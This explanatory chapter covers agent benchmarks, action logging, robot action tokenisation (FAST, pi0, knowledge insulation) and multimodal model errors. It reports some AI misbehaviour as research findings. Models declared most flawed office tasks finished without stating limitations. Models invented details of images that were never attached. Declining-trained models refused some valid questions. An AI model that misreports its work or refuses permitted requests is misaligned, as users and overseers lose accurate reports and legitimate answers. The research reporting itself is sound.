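Scores on short tasks rose quickly. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 completed 47.3% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% a few months later. Researchers have since moved to harder tests. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take an agent more than 250 steps on average, and most would take a skilled person over an hour. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so a model can earn partial credit.

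The best run on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, by Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, earned 77.7% of the partial credit and fully completed 44.3% of the tasks. If the model had an independent 78% chance at each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete only about one task in a thousand, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Snorkel AI reports that the completion rate falls sharply as tasks get longer, and that agents repeat earlier work or follow outdated plans when they have to keep track of something that isn't on the screen.

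On a subset of these tasks that works offline, OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The saving in time is clearer than the gain in score. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, with partial credit more than nine points lower than the first and no explanation for the difference.

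GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released on 26 October 2026, is a cheaper model built for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* gives results on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks such as turning architectural drawings into a 3D model. At medium effort, Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, at about a third of the cost. It also matched GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the price per token. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the exam was 59.3%. On version 1.1 of the exam, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra first with 47.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the versions and scoring may differ.

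### What each kind of action leaves in a log

The format of an action also affects what someone can later learn from the log, the stored record of what a model did:

| Action | Possible log entry | What a reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | create_event, "Concert", 20:00 | the poster, to check the time |
| Click | click (210, 237) | the screenshot just before the click |
| Keystrokes | "200", Enter | the field that was active |
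| Code | a loop that changes every row of a column | the file before and after |

Tool calls are the easiest actions to interpret because their names and arguments specify the intended action. Click coordinates alone don't show whether the target was "Save" or "Delete". A stored screenshot can help identify the target, but it can mislead if the page changed between the screenshot and the click.

Many agents can batch actions, sending several clicks and keystrokes in one call, which saves time and sometimes improves results. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks with batched actions and 18.5% without. But the model doesn't see the screen between the actions in a batch, and the record doesn't include those intermediate screens unless the software saves extra screenshots.

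Code records the exact procedure, and a reader can rerun it on a copy of the files. Its effects are harder to see, since the same short line can alter a single cell or delete a whole folder, depending on a variable's value.

The model's closing message is a poor substitute for any of these records. In the office tests, Artificial Analysis counted 400 finished attempts that had lost points. In 349 of them, the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The grading program found the errors by opening the saved files.

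## How are robot commands represented?

A robot command is a list of numbers, usually with a target for each joint. In *CLIFT* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini Robotics controls the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, by outputting target angles for the joints of both arms and hands, walking speeds, and a direction for the body to face. A separate controller turns these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced, so the model can move a hand towards a cup without calculating how the legs must compensate.

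A network like this is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot commands. Developers usually start from a pretrained model that takes in images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Most recent models for robot arms predict an action chunk, a short sequence of *H* future commands, in one go:

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

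Chunks make movements more consistent and limit compounding errors, in which each small mistake takes the robot further from the situations in its training data. But the robot may not react to new images while it carries out a chunk. In *CLIFT* a chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, and the model plans again only when the chunk ends. If someone moves the cup a tenth of a second into the chunk, the hand keeps moving toward the old position for another 1.5 seconds.

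### One token for each number

A chunk consists of real numbers, but a language model outputs entries from a fixed list. The simplest way to bridge the gap is to round. For each joint, software finds the smallest and largest values in the training data, divides the range between them into 256 equal bins, and replaces every value *a* with the number of its bin:

$$k = \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} \right\rfloor$$

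Each bin gets a token in the language model's vocabulary. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces this method to RT-2, the 2023 model that gave the field its name. The open model OpenVLA uses it too. The next-token loss stays the same, and no extra layers are needed.

The rounding does little harm. If a shoulder joint covers 180 degrees, a bin is 0.7 degrees wide and the error is at most 0.35 degrees, which moves a hand 60 centimetres away by about 4 millimetres. The number of tokens is a bigger problem. A chunk of 50 commands with seven values each takes 350 tokens, which the model has to generate one after another. Even without long chunks, RT-2 produced only one to three commands a second and OpenVLA about six, while recordings of robots folding shirts contain 50 a second.

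Binning also makes it hard to learn smooth movements. Suppose the shoulder turns at 9 degrees a second. At five commands a second, it moves 1.8 degrees between commands, or about two and a half bins, so its token always changes. At 50 commands a second, it moves about a quarter of a bin, so its token stays the same about three times in four. Without using the camera image or the instruction, a model can then give the joint's previous token a probability of 75% and the next bin 25%, for an average loss of 0.56, compared with 5.55 for a uniform guess among 256 bins.

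During training, the previous tokens come from a recording of a person who moved the arm correctly, so copying them works well. On the robot, the model generates the previous tokens itself, and if it copies them, the arm hardly moves.

In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a small transformer that had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They sampled the same curves at 25 to 800 steps. With bins, the error was low at 25 steps and rose steeply as the steps became finer, until the model repeated its first value. The curves were no more complex at 800 steps, so the representation must have caused the failure. The same weakness may explain why OpenVLA learned well from robot data with few commands per second but struggled with DROID, which was recorded at 15 commands per second.

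### Compressing a second of movement

Pertsch and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, UC Berkeley and Stanford, concluded that a movement needs compressing before a model learns to predict it. Their tokeniser, FAST, uses the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG images. It converts one second of motion in five steps:

1. Rescale each joint's values so that the 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data become −1 and 1. Rare extreme values then can't stretch the scale.
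2. Apply the cosine transform to each joint separately. This describes the movement as a sum of waves, from slow to fast.
3. Multiply the results by 10 and round them to whole numbers. Most of the fast waves become zero.
4. Put the numbers in one list that starts with the slowest wave of every joint, then the next slowest, and so on.
5. Merge combinations that occur often into single tokens, using byte-pair encoding, the method that builds word fragments for text. The resulting list has 1,024 tokens, which replace the least used entries in the language model's list.

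For a joint with the values $a_0, \ldots, a_{H-1}$, the strength of wave *k* is

$$C_k = s_k \sum_{n=0}^{H-1} a_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2H}\right), \qquad s_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}}, \quad s_k = \sqrt{\frac{2}{H}} \ \text{ for } k > 0$$

For example, a joint that moves steadily through 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has the four strengths 0.30, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. Multiplying by 10 and rounding gives 3, −2, 0 and 0. To decode them, software divides by 10 and reverses the transform, which gives about 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28. The largest error is 0.02, or 1% of the range from −1 to 1. With a factor of 100, the rounded numbers would be 30, −22, 0 and −2. The largest error would be less than 0.004, but the tokeniser would have to store a third non-zero number.

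Four values leave little to save. Over a full second at 50 commands, however, a smooth movement still has only a few strong waves, and the last step squeezes the long runs of zeros into a few tokens. For one second of motion, the team counted:

| Robot data | Values per command | Commands per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
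| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts with two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs close to 30 tokens per arm at every command rate except the lowest, so the count seems to depend on the complexity of the movement rather than the sampling rate. Copying also stops working, because the strength of one wave is little help in predicting the strength of the next. The robot behaved more steadily when the model predicted the slow waves first, which settled the overall shape of the movement before its details.

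On real robots, models trained with FAST learned to clear a table and fold shirts, while models trained with bins made no progress on either task. Pertsch and colleagues also tried a small neural network that learned its own compression. It worked far better than bins, but FAST matched or beat it, particularly on dexterous tasks. FAST performed worse without the merging step but still beat bins. These comparisons suggest that compression matters more than the use of the cosine transform.

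FAST also made DROID usable for training. A model trained on DROID with FAST could pick up objects, open cupboards and turn on taps in unfamiliar rooms on three university campuses, with no further training. The team then trained a general version of the tokeniser on a million one-second chunks of commands from many kinds of robot, and it worked about as well as versions fitted to a single dataset.

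### Action experts

A model can also avoid rounding. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a Physical Intelligence model that produces continuous commands by flow matching, the method that mixed-modality models use for images. It is built on PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text. The team added an action expert, a set of 300 million parameters that starts from random values and handles only the robot's joint readings and commands.

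The design resembles BAGEL's two towers. The backbone's weights process images and words, the expert's weights process the 50 commands in a chunk, and the two groups interact through attention. Each command is one continuous token that can attend to the images, the instruction and the other commands in the chunk.

The training loss has the same form as the one for images, with the correct chunk *A* in place of the picture and ε again as the noise:

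$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{action}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

Here *o* stands for the images, the instruction and the joint readings. The convention is the reverse of the one used earlier for images, since τ = 0 means pure noise and τ = 1 means a finished chunk. Black and colleagues print the target as ε − *A*, but their rule for generating a chunk adds the prediction at every step, which works only with *A* − ε:

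$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Generating a chunk takes ten steps, so δ is 0.1.

Flow matching has an advantage when several movements would be correct. If half the people in the recordings reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a model trained to output one chunk with the smallest squared error would learn the average and knock the bottle over. A flow-matching model can generate the left movement from one sample of noise and the right movement from another.

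$\pi_0$ is also fast because it processes the images and the instruction once and stores their keys and values, so the ten steps run only the small expert. On the same graphics card, $\pi_0$ typically takes 100 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk, while the version that predicts FAST tokens takes about 750 milliseconds because it generates 30 to 60 tokens one by one, each passing through the full language model.

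In training, however, the FAST version has the advantage. Pertsch and colleagues trained it on $\pi_0$'s mixture of about 10,000 hours of robot data, and it matched $\pi_0$'s performance with a fifth of the computing time. It also followed instructions better than $\pi_0$, which often failed to follow them in the DROID tests.

### Protecting the backbone's knowledge

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, traced both weaknesses of $\pi_0$ to the untrained expert. The expert attends to the backbone's keys $K_b$ and values $V_b$, so its errors also change the backbone's parameters $\theta_b$:

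$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{action}}}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{action}}}{\partial (K_b, V_b)} \cdot \frac{\partial (K_b, V_b)}{\partial \theta_b}$$

The first factor depends on the expert's weights, which are random at the start. Early updates therefore change the backbone in ways that have little to do with what its vectors mean, and can damage links such as the one between the word "spoon" and images of spoons. A new connector causes the same problem in late alignment.

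Robot data does little to repair such damage. If the people in the recordings nearly always cleared away the rubbish on a table, the model can predict the movement from the image without using the instruction. In one of the team's examples, a person told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, and $\pi_0$ picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

Freezing the backbone protects it completely, but with it frozen, the robot scored 0%. PaliGemma had never trained on robot data, and its features lacked information the expert needed. The backbone therefore has to learn about movement without learning from the expert.

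Driess and colleagues solved this by training the backbone to predict the same movements as FAST tokens. The expert learns continuous commands alongside it, and a stop-gradient operation, sg, blocks its updates at the border. For the action tokens, attention becomes

$$\text{output}_a = P_{ab}\,\text{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa} V_a$$

where $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the weights that action tokens give to the backbone's tokens and to each other. The operation leaves the values unchanged on the way forward and sets their gradient to zero on the way back. The keys get the same treatment. The total loss is

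$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}) + \alpha\, L_{\text{action}}$$

with the mask $m_i$ selecting the words and FAST tokens that the model should predict. Since the two terms now update separate weights, the balance between them matters much less than in Transfusion, and the team set α to 1. FAST tokens and continuous commands can't attend to each other, because either would reveal the answer to the other. On the robot, the model skips the FAST tokens and runs only the expert.

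The team calls this knowledge insulation. They also train the model on captions, questions about pictures and other data without robot commands, so that the backbone keeps using its older skills.

In one test, a robot had to open a kitchen drawer and put a specified item inside, in a room not in its training data. The insulated model did best. $\pi_0$ and a version without the stop-gradient had trouble following the instruction, while the FAST version interpreted it correctly but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer. On table clearing, $\pi_0$ needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. Insulation adds about 20% more computation to each step but still requires much less overall.

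Other results are less clear. On DROID, the insulated model scored 0.55, $\pi_0$ 0.49 and the FAST version 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09, so the ranges overlap. On a set of long simulated tasks, the insulated model completed 85.8%, while a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous commands directly completed 94.5%. A model without the stop-gradient could also follow instructions well when its training data included captions and picture questions. Either the stop-gradient or this added data offers some protection, so the stop-gradient matters most for developers who train on robot data alone. Physical Intelligence ran these comparisons itself and retrained its competitors' designs on its own data. This makes the training conditions more equal, but the results lack an outside check.

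A separate result in the study gives some support to the explanation involving random weights. The team adapted Transfusion to robot commands, using the backbone's own weights to remove the noise and adding only small input and output layers. This model followed instructions better than $\pi_0$.

The backbone's knowledge of what a colander looks like helps a robot choose one, but gives it no practice in gripping it. In the team's tests with unfamiliar objects, training on captions and picture questions made a large difference to whether the robot went for the right object. Kadam and Parsa report a similar pattern for $\pi_{0.5}$, a related model that cleans homes it has never been in. Web data mainly helped it with objects missing from the robot data, and didn't have a statistically significant effect on overall success.

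### Chunks per second and commands per second

Papers quote two kinds of speed: how often a model can compute a new chunk of commands, and how many commands the robot receives each second. Driess and colleagues give the first, the control frequency, as 10 hertz for $\pi_0$ (a chunk every 100 milliseconds) and 1.3 hertz for the FAST version (a chunk every 750 milliseconds). Because a chunk contains many commands, the robot can still receive 50 commands a second in both cases.

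A robot that stopped to compute after every second of movement would stand still 43% of the time with FAST tokens and 9% of the time with the expert. In the table-clearing test, the FAST version took twice as long to finish as the insulated model.

A robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. But the two chunks may not fit together. If the old one goes around the bottle on the left and the new one goes around it on the right, the arm jerks as it switches. A method called real-time chunking treats the commands that will run during the computation as fixed, then fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues them smoothly. It works with existing flow-matching models without retraining.

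### Numbers as ordinary text

VLA-0, a model with 3 billion parameters, writes each command as plain numbers using the digits already in its token list, so it needs no bins, compression or expert. Kadam and Parsa report that it beat several models with more complex designs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, without general training on robot data. It made only four predictions a second on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card, because each movement contains many numbers and every number takes at least one token.

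The result gives some reason to doubt that more elaborate representations are needed, but LIBERO is easier than real use. Some models with near-perfect scores on such tests fail after small changes to the scene. Training details can also matter more than the choice of representation. According to the survey, SimVLA, a simple design with half a billion parameters and a standardised training procedure, matched far larger models. Its developers argue that many published gains are hard to separate from differences in training.

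If ordinary text is enough for commands, a robot might not need a specialised model. VLA-0 doesn't settle this, because it learned each real task from 100 demonstrations. *Show-Harness* (2026), subtitled "Just a VLM Agent Can Play Robots", proposes using a general vision-language model as the controller.

General models can most easily give instructions at a higher level than joint angles, such as "pick up the cup" or a point in the camera image. Pertsch and colleagues note that this can work with few or no robot examples, but that engineers must then design controllers to turn the instructions into movement, which limits what the robot can do. For example, a controller for grasping and placing can't tie a bow, even if the general model plans well.

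Several systems therefore combine the two kinds of model. In Hi Robot, one model turns an open-ended request into short instructions, and $\pi_0$ carries them out. In HAMSTER, one model draws the hand's path as a line on the camera image, and a second model follows it. Lines on images are easy to label, so the first model can learn from easily collected data that doesn't come from the robot itself. Other models write out a plan in words before they act.

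### Learning actions from video

Recordings of robots are scarce because a person has to operate the robot for every hour of data. Videos of people using their hands are plentiful but contain no robot commands. Latent actions are a way for models to learn from these videos despite the missing commands.

LAPA, one of the models in the survey, starts by training an autoencoder on pairs of video frames. The encoder *E* receives an earlier frame $o_t$ and a later frame $o_{t+k}$, and compresses the difference into a few discrete codes *z*. The decoder *D* has to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the codes:

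$$z = \text{quantise}\big(E(o_t, o_{t+k})\big), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+k} = D(o_t, z)$$

Because the decoder already has the earlier frame, the codes only need to describe what changed, such as a hand moving to the left. A vision-language model then learns to predict the codes from the earlier frame and an instruction. Only the last step, in which the model learns to turn codes into real commands, needs expensive robot data, and a small amount is enough.

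However, a code can describe any change, even an irrelevant one such as a shaking camera or a person walking past. Rebuilding every pixel makes this worse because the codes must then account for moving shadows too. UniVLA compares DINOv2 features of the frames instead of their pixels, and is designed to keep only the changes that matter for the task. VLA-JEPA, trained on 76,000 robot recordings and 220,000 videos of people, also predicts features of future frames, so it isn't trained to reproduce irrelevant visual detail.

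Another option is to treat a person's hand like a robot's. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 describes each action as a movement of the hand relative to its current position, so the same description works for a person and a robot. NVIDIA added 20,000 hours of first-person video to the model's training data, twice the hours of robot data used to train $\pi_0$. *HuGe* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole humanoid robots. It trains mainly on first-person recordings of people and uses robot data to adapt the model to the robot's body and to particular tasks. *HuGe* kept three existing designs unchanged, including $\pi_0$'s, so this kind of data doesn't require a new way of representing commands.

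### Predicting images as well as actions

A world-action model predicts what the camera will show next as well as what the robot should do. With *o* for the current image, *o'* for a future one and ℓ for the instruction, the task can be split in two:

$$p(o', A \mid o, \ell) = p(o' \mid o, \ell)\; p(A \mid o, o', \ell)$$

The first part is predicting how the scene should look once the robot has made progress, which a model can learn from video without commands. The second is working out which movement leads from the current image to the predicted one, which requires robot data. GR-2 first trained to generate video on 38 million web clips, then learned to predict video and actions together from about 40,000 robot recordings.

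Predicting images takes a lot of computation. A second of two-armed shirt folding takes 53 FAST tokens, while a single small picture takes 256 tokens in Tong and colleagues' model. VLA-JEPA reduces the computation by predicting features instead of pictures. $\pi_{0.7}$ does so by using a small separate model to generate an occasional picture of the next subgoal, and the robot keeps moving while the next picture is generated. These are the only two of the 22 main models in Kadam and Parsa's comparison that predict future observations.

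A model can also learn the reverse, $p(o' \mid o, A)$, in which the action is given and the image is the output. Tong and colleagues tested this with navigation. They wrote each movement as ordinary text, and the model predicted the next camera view from that text and the earlier views. A program can use such a model to plan by predicting the view after each of several possible movements and choosing the movement whose view best matches a picture of the goal.

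Text suits navigation because a few numbers can describe a step and a turn, but one second of shirt folding would take 700 numbers. The navigation test shows that a general mixed-modality model can connect actions with their visual effects, but it leaves open whether text is practical for dexterous work.

Rho-1 goes further towards a single representation, since it represents robot actions as tokens in the same sequence as text, images and video. In principle, such a model could predict an action from an image or an image from an action. But the lighthouse session that Reka published didn't involve a robot, so it provides no evidence of how well Rho-1 controls one.

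### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google's first Gemini Robotics model, a commercial system from 2025, ran its backbone in a data centre and a smaller action decoder on the robot. Each new chunk of commands took about 250 milliseconds from image to movement, and the robot received 50 commands a second. According to Kadam and Parsa, Google didn't describe how it connected or trained the two parts.

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the current version in November 2026 as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. Only Google's robotics partners can use it. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, Google tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, the success rate was 30 to 100% higher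 than the previous baseline's, and the robot worked 20 to 30% faster.

These gains are hard to interpret without the underlying success rates. If they are relative, a 100% increase could mean a rise from 45% to 90%, which might make a robot useful, or from 10% to 20%, which wouldn't.

Google also tried the model on working car production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk containers in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. A Gemini Robotics-ER model, which outputs only text, kept track of the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands.

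The robot succeeded 96% of the time, a figure that EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also attributes to Google. This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the robot worked with real parts in a real factory. But as 凤凰网 points out, Google hasn't published the number of attempts, how long they took or whether the robot kept pace with the line. The true success rate could plausibly be between 87% and 99% if the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, or between 95% and 97% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

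The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as one success. If it refers to single brackets, and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time. A person or another machine would have to find and correct the mistakes in the other containers.

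## What errors come from combining modalities?

A text-only model can't have modal aphasia, because it has only one modality. It also can't make the more common error of answering a question about a picture from memory.

### Familiar pictures with one change

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to familiar pictures, giving birds a third leg, the Adidas logo a fourth stripe and game boards an extra row. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17% overall and 2% for animals, and 76% of their answers matched what is normally true. Removing the background raised the average to 38%, but asking the models to check their answers barely helped.

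*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal and an altered version. With reasoning switched off, 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Errors from poor counting alone would be more spread out. The models overlooked a missing part, such as a dog's fourth leg, much more often than an added one.

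The rise from 17% to 49.5% doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because the two tests use different pictures and CounterCount offers four options, so guessing scores 25%. Comparing models within CounterCount gives better evidence, and larger models did better in most families. Even the best model on altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B, scored only 64.6%.

When a model miscounts an animal's legs in an altered image, the picture itself triggers the error, though researchers often blame the language prior. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, and the results hardly changed. The model apparently recognises the parrot in the picture and recalls how many legs a parrot has instead of counting them. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images were altered. Reasoning added 3.8 points in the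 four models tested with it.

The strength of the effect also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2% on original pictures to 15.1% on altered ones, but its accuracy on industrial pictures rose from 72.6% to 85.1%.

### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace such errors to the training loss. For a question *Q*, an image *V* and an answer *A*, they compare the best possible model that ignores the image with the best possible model that uses it:

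$$L_{\text{ignores image}} - L_{\text{uses image}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

*H* is the lowest average loss that a model can reach with the given information, and *I* is how much the image adds once the question is known. Suppose 99 of every 100 dogs in the training pictures have four visible legs and one has three. A model that ignores the pictures and gives "four" a probability of 99% has an average loss of only 0.056, so using the pictures can't reduce the loss by more than that. If the question is about a car's colour and four colours are equally common, the lowest average loss without the picture is 1.39, about 25 times as much. Training therefore strongly favours using the image for car colours, but barely does so for dogs' legs. A long text-only phase may make the model more likely to ignore images, as the research on "vision laziness" suggests.

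### Descriptions of missing images

Training examples also rarely include a question whose image is missing, so the model doesn't learn to say that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, its answers often included heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming report about a scan the model never received.

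Ahmed and colleagues reduced this error by adding the missing cases to the training data. They paired each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. Across ten open models, the share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Blank images no longer caused the error, and most remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's scan. However, models sometimes declined valid questions, at rates of 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

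### What a score of 80% says about seeing

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image, so a benchmark can reward guessing. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six image and video tests and found that they kept, on average, 70 to 80% of their scores when the images were missing. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10%.

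Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, a model can answer 60 of them from the text alone, and it scores 80%. If it gets all 60 right that way, it has answered 20 of the other 40 correctly. Some of those 20 are lucky guesses. If the model finds the answer in the image for a share *s* of the 40 and guesses the rest, then

$$40\left(s + \frac{1-s}{4}\right) = 20, \qquad s = \frac{1}{3}$$

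The model may therefore have needed the image for only about 13 of the 100 questions. But it may also have used the image for all 80 correct answers, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The calculation changes if 60% is the model's measured score without images, because that score already includes lucky guesses. About 47 questions would then be answerable from text, and the other 13 correct answers would be lucky guesses. By the same method, a score of 80% with images means the model found the answer in the image for half of the remaining 53 questions.

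Results on real tests come close to this example. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49 to 60% without the image and 57 to 94% with it. GPT-6 Luna clearly used the images, since its score rose from 54.3% to 88.4%, three quarters of the way to a perfect score. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a diagram test, and 51.2% on MMMU, where Dynin-Omni scored 52.8 with images.

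Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three tests, and GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy test fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing would score 20% on that test, since each question has five options. The filter therefore seems too strict, because it removes questions that models got right by luck and keeps those whose wording misleads them.

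Writing better questions avoids this problem. On the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models scored 40 to 69% with the image and only 5 to 9% without it. Telling a model that the image is missing can make a test underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment.

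### When the encoder has the information

A model can also fail to use visual information that its encoder has captured. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with a direct readout of their own image encoders. On tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures, the full models did much worse than their encoders, sometimes close to chance, even though the visual information was still accessible in the models' later layers. According to the paper's project page, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector, which suggests that the language model was the main bottleneck.

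Counting shows a similar gap. Vo and colleagues report that a linear probe on encoder features counted legs with 95% accuracy. The probe was trained on that exact task, so the result shows that the features contain the information, but not that a language model could easily use it.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, concludes that models can lose visual information between the encoder and the output. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that the question asked about. The main comparison used 83 pictures for which the blur barely affected the output of one model, Qwen3-VL. Linear probes on the encoders of six models detected the blur with 72 to 79% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, but the models' preferred answers changed for only 2 to 11% of the pictures. However, detecting blur is easier than answering the question, and the answer shouldn't change if a blurred dog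 is still recognisable as a dog. Selecting pictures for which the blur barely affected one model also makes unchanged answers more likely.

CounterCount tests this more directly. When Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly, it gave 35% more attention to the relevant parts of the picture than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points across 14 open models, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most of them.

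*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. The drop isn't necessarily a fault, because the last layers have to prepare the next word. A probe that averages an encoder's features may also miss information that is present, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out.

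### Small text, large counts and short events

Other details never reach the backbone in usable form, because the image has too few tokens or the software skips the relevant frame. Reading small text and counting objects depend heavily on such details, and both have improved quickly. In Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026), a set of tests by a computer-vision company, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro named every object correctly but scored below 72% on counting and below 73% on reading text. Their successors did much better:

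| Model | Counting | Reading text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 90.1% | 87.2% |

The reading scores come from single runs, and the tests don't show which of the remaining errors are due to a lack of tokens.

Zooming in is one remedy. If a model crops a region a quarter of the picture's width and height and enlarges it, the region gets 256 tokens instead of 16. This works only if the model zooms in when it needs to. In Vo and colleagues' tests, o4-mini used its image tools on just 30% of the questions, and access to them raised its counting accuracy by only two points. Changing the resolution of the altered pictures also made little difference, so more pixels don't help much when a model answers from memory.

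More tokens can make a large pattern harder to find. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with content hidden in a detailed scene. The models recognised the hidden content when the picture was shrunk so that the content covered six or ten consecutive tokens, but missed it when it covered 666.

A model that sees only sampled frames of a video can miss brief events between them. Asadi and colleagues sampled at most 50 frames from each video in two standard tests, or one every 12 seconds for a ten-minute video. The models kept at least 60% of their scores on each test even when given no frames, so a good result is weak evidence that a model can catch brief events.

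### When modalities disagree

If a question mentions a tumour but the attached scan shows a healthy knee, the model's answer depends on which input it relies on. Training favours whichever modality best predicted the answer in similar examples. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, models often followed the question and answered as if they had received the right image.

Text inside a picture can also cause errors. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to altered pictures, for example "Adidas" to a logo with four stripes, counting accuracy fell by another two to six points. Those names were accurate, but an attacker can add misleading text.

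None of these experiments includes sound. In most videos the sound and the picture agree, so the training data probably contains few conflicts such as a person saying "yes" while shaking their head. In robot models the image often overrides the instruction, so text is not always the dominant modality.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which VLA-0 did well, tests robot models on the same tasks they trained on, with barely visible changes in where objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ had scored above 90% on the original tasks, but their success rates fell to zero when objects were placed far enough from their usual positions. $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

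The robots' movements suggest that the models had memorised the scenes. In a task with a bottle of salad dressing, the robot reached for its usual spot even after the researchers had removed the bottle. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still picked up the salad dressing.

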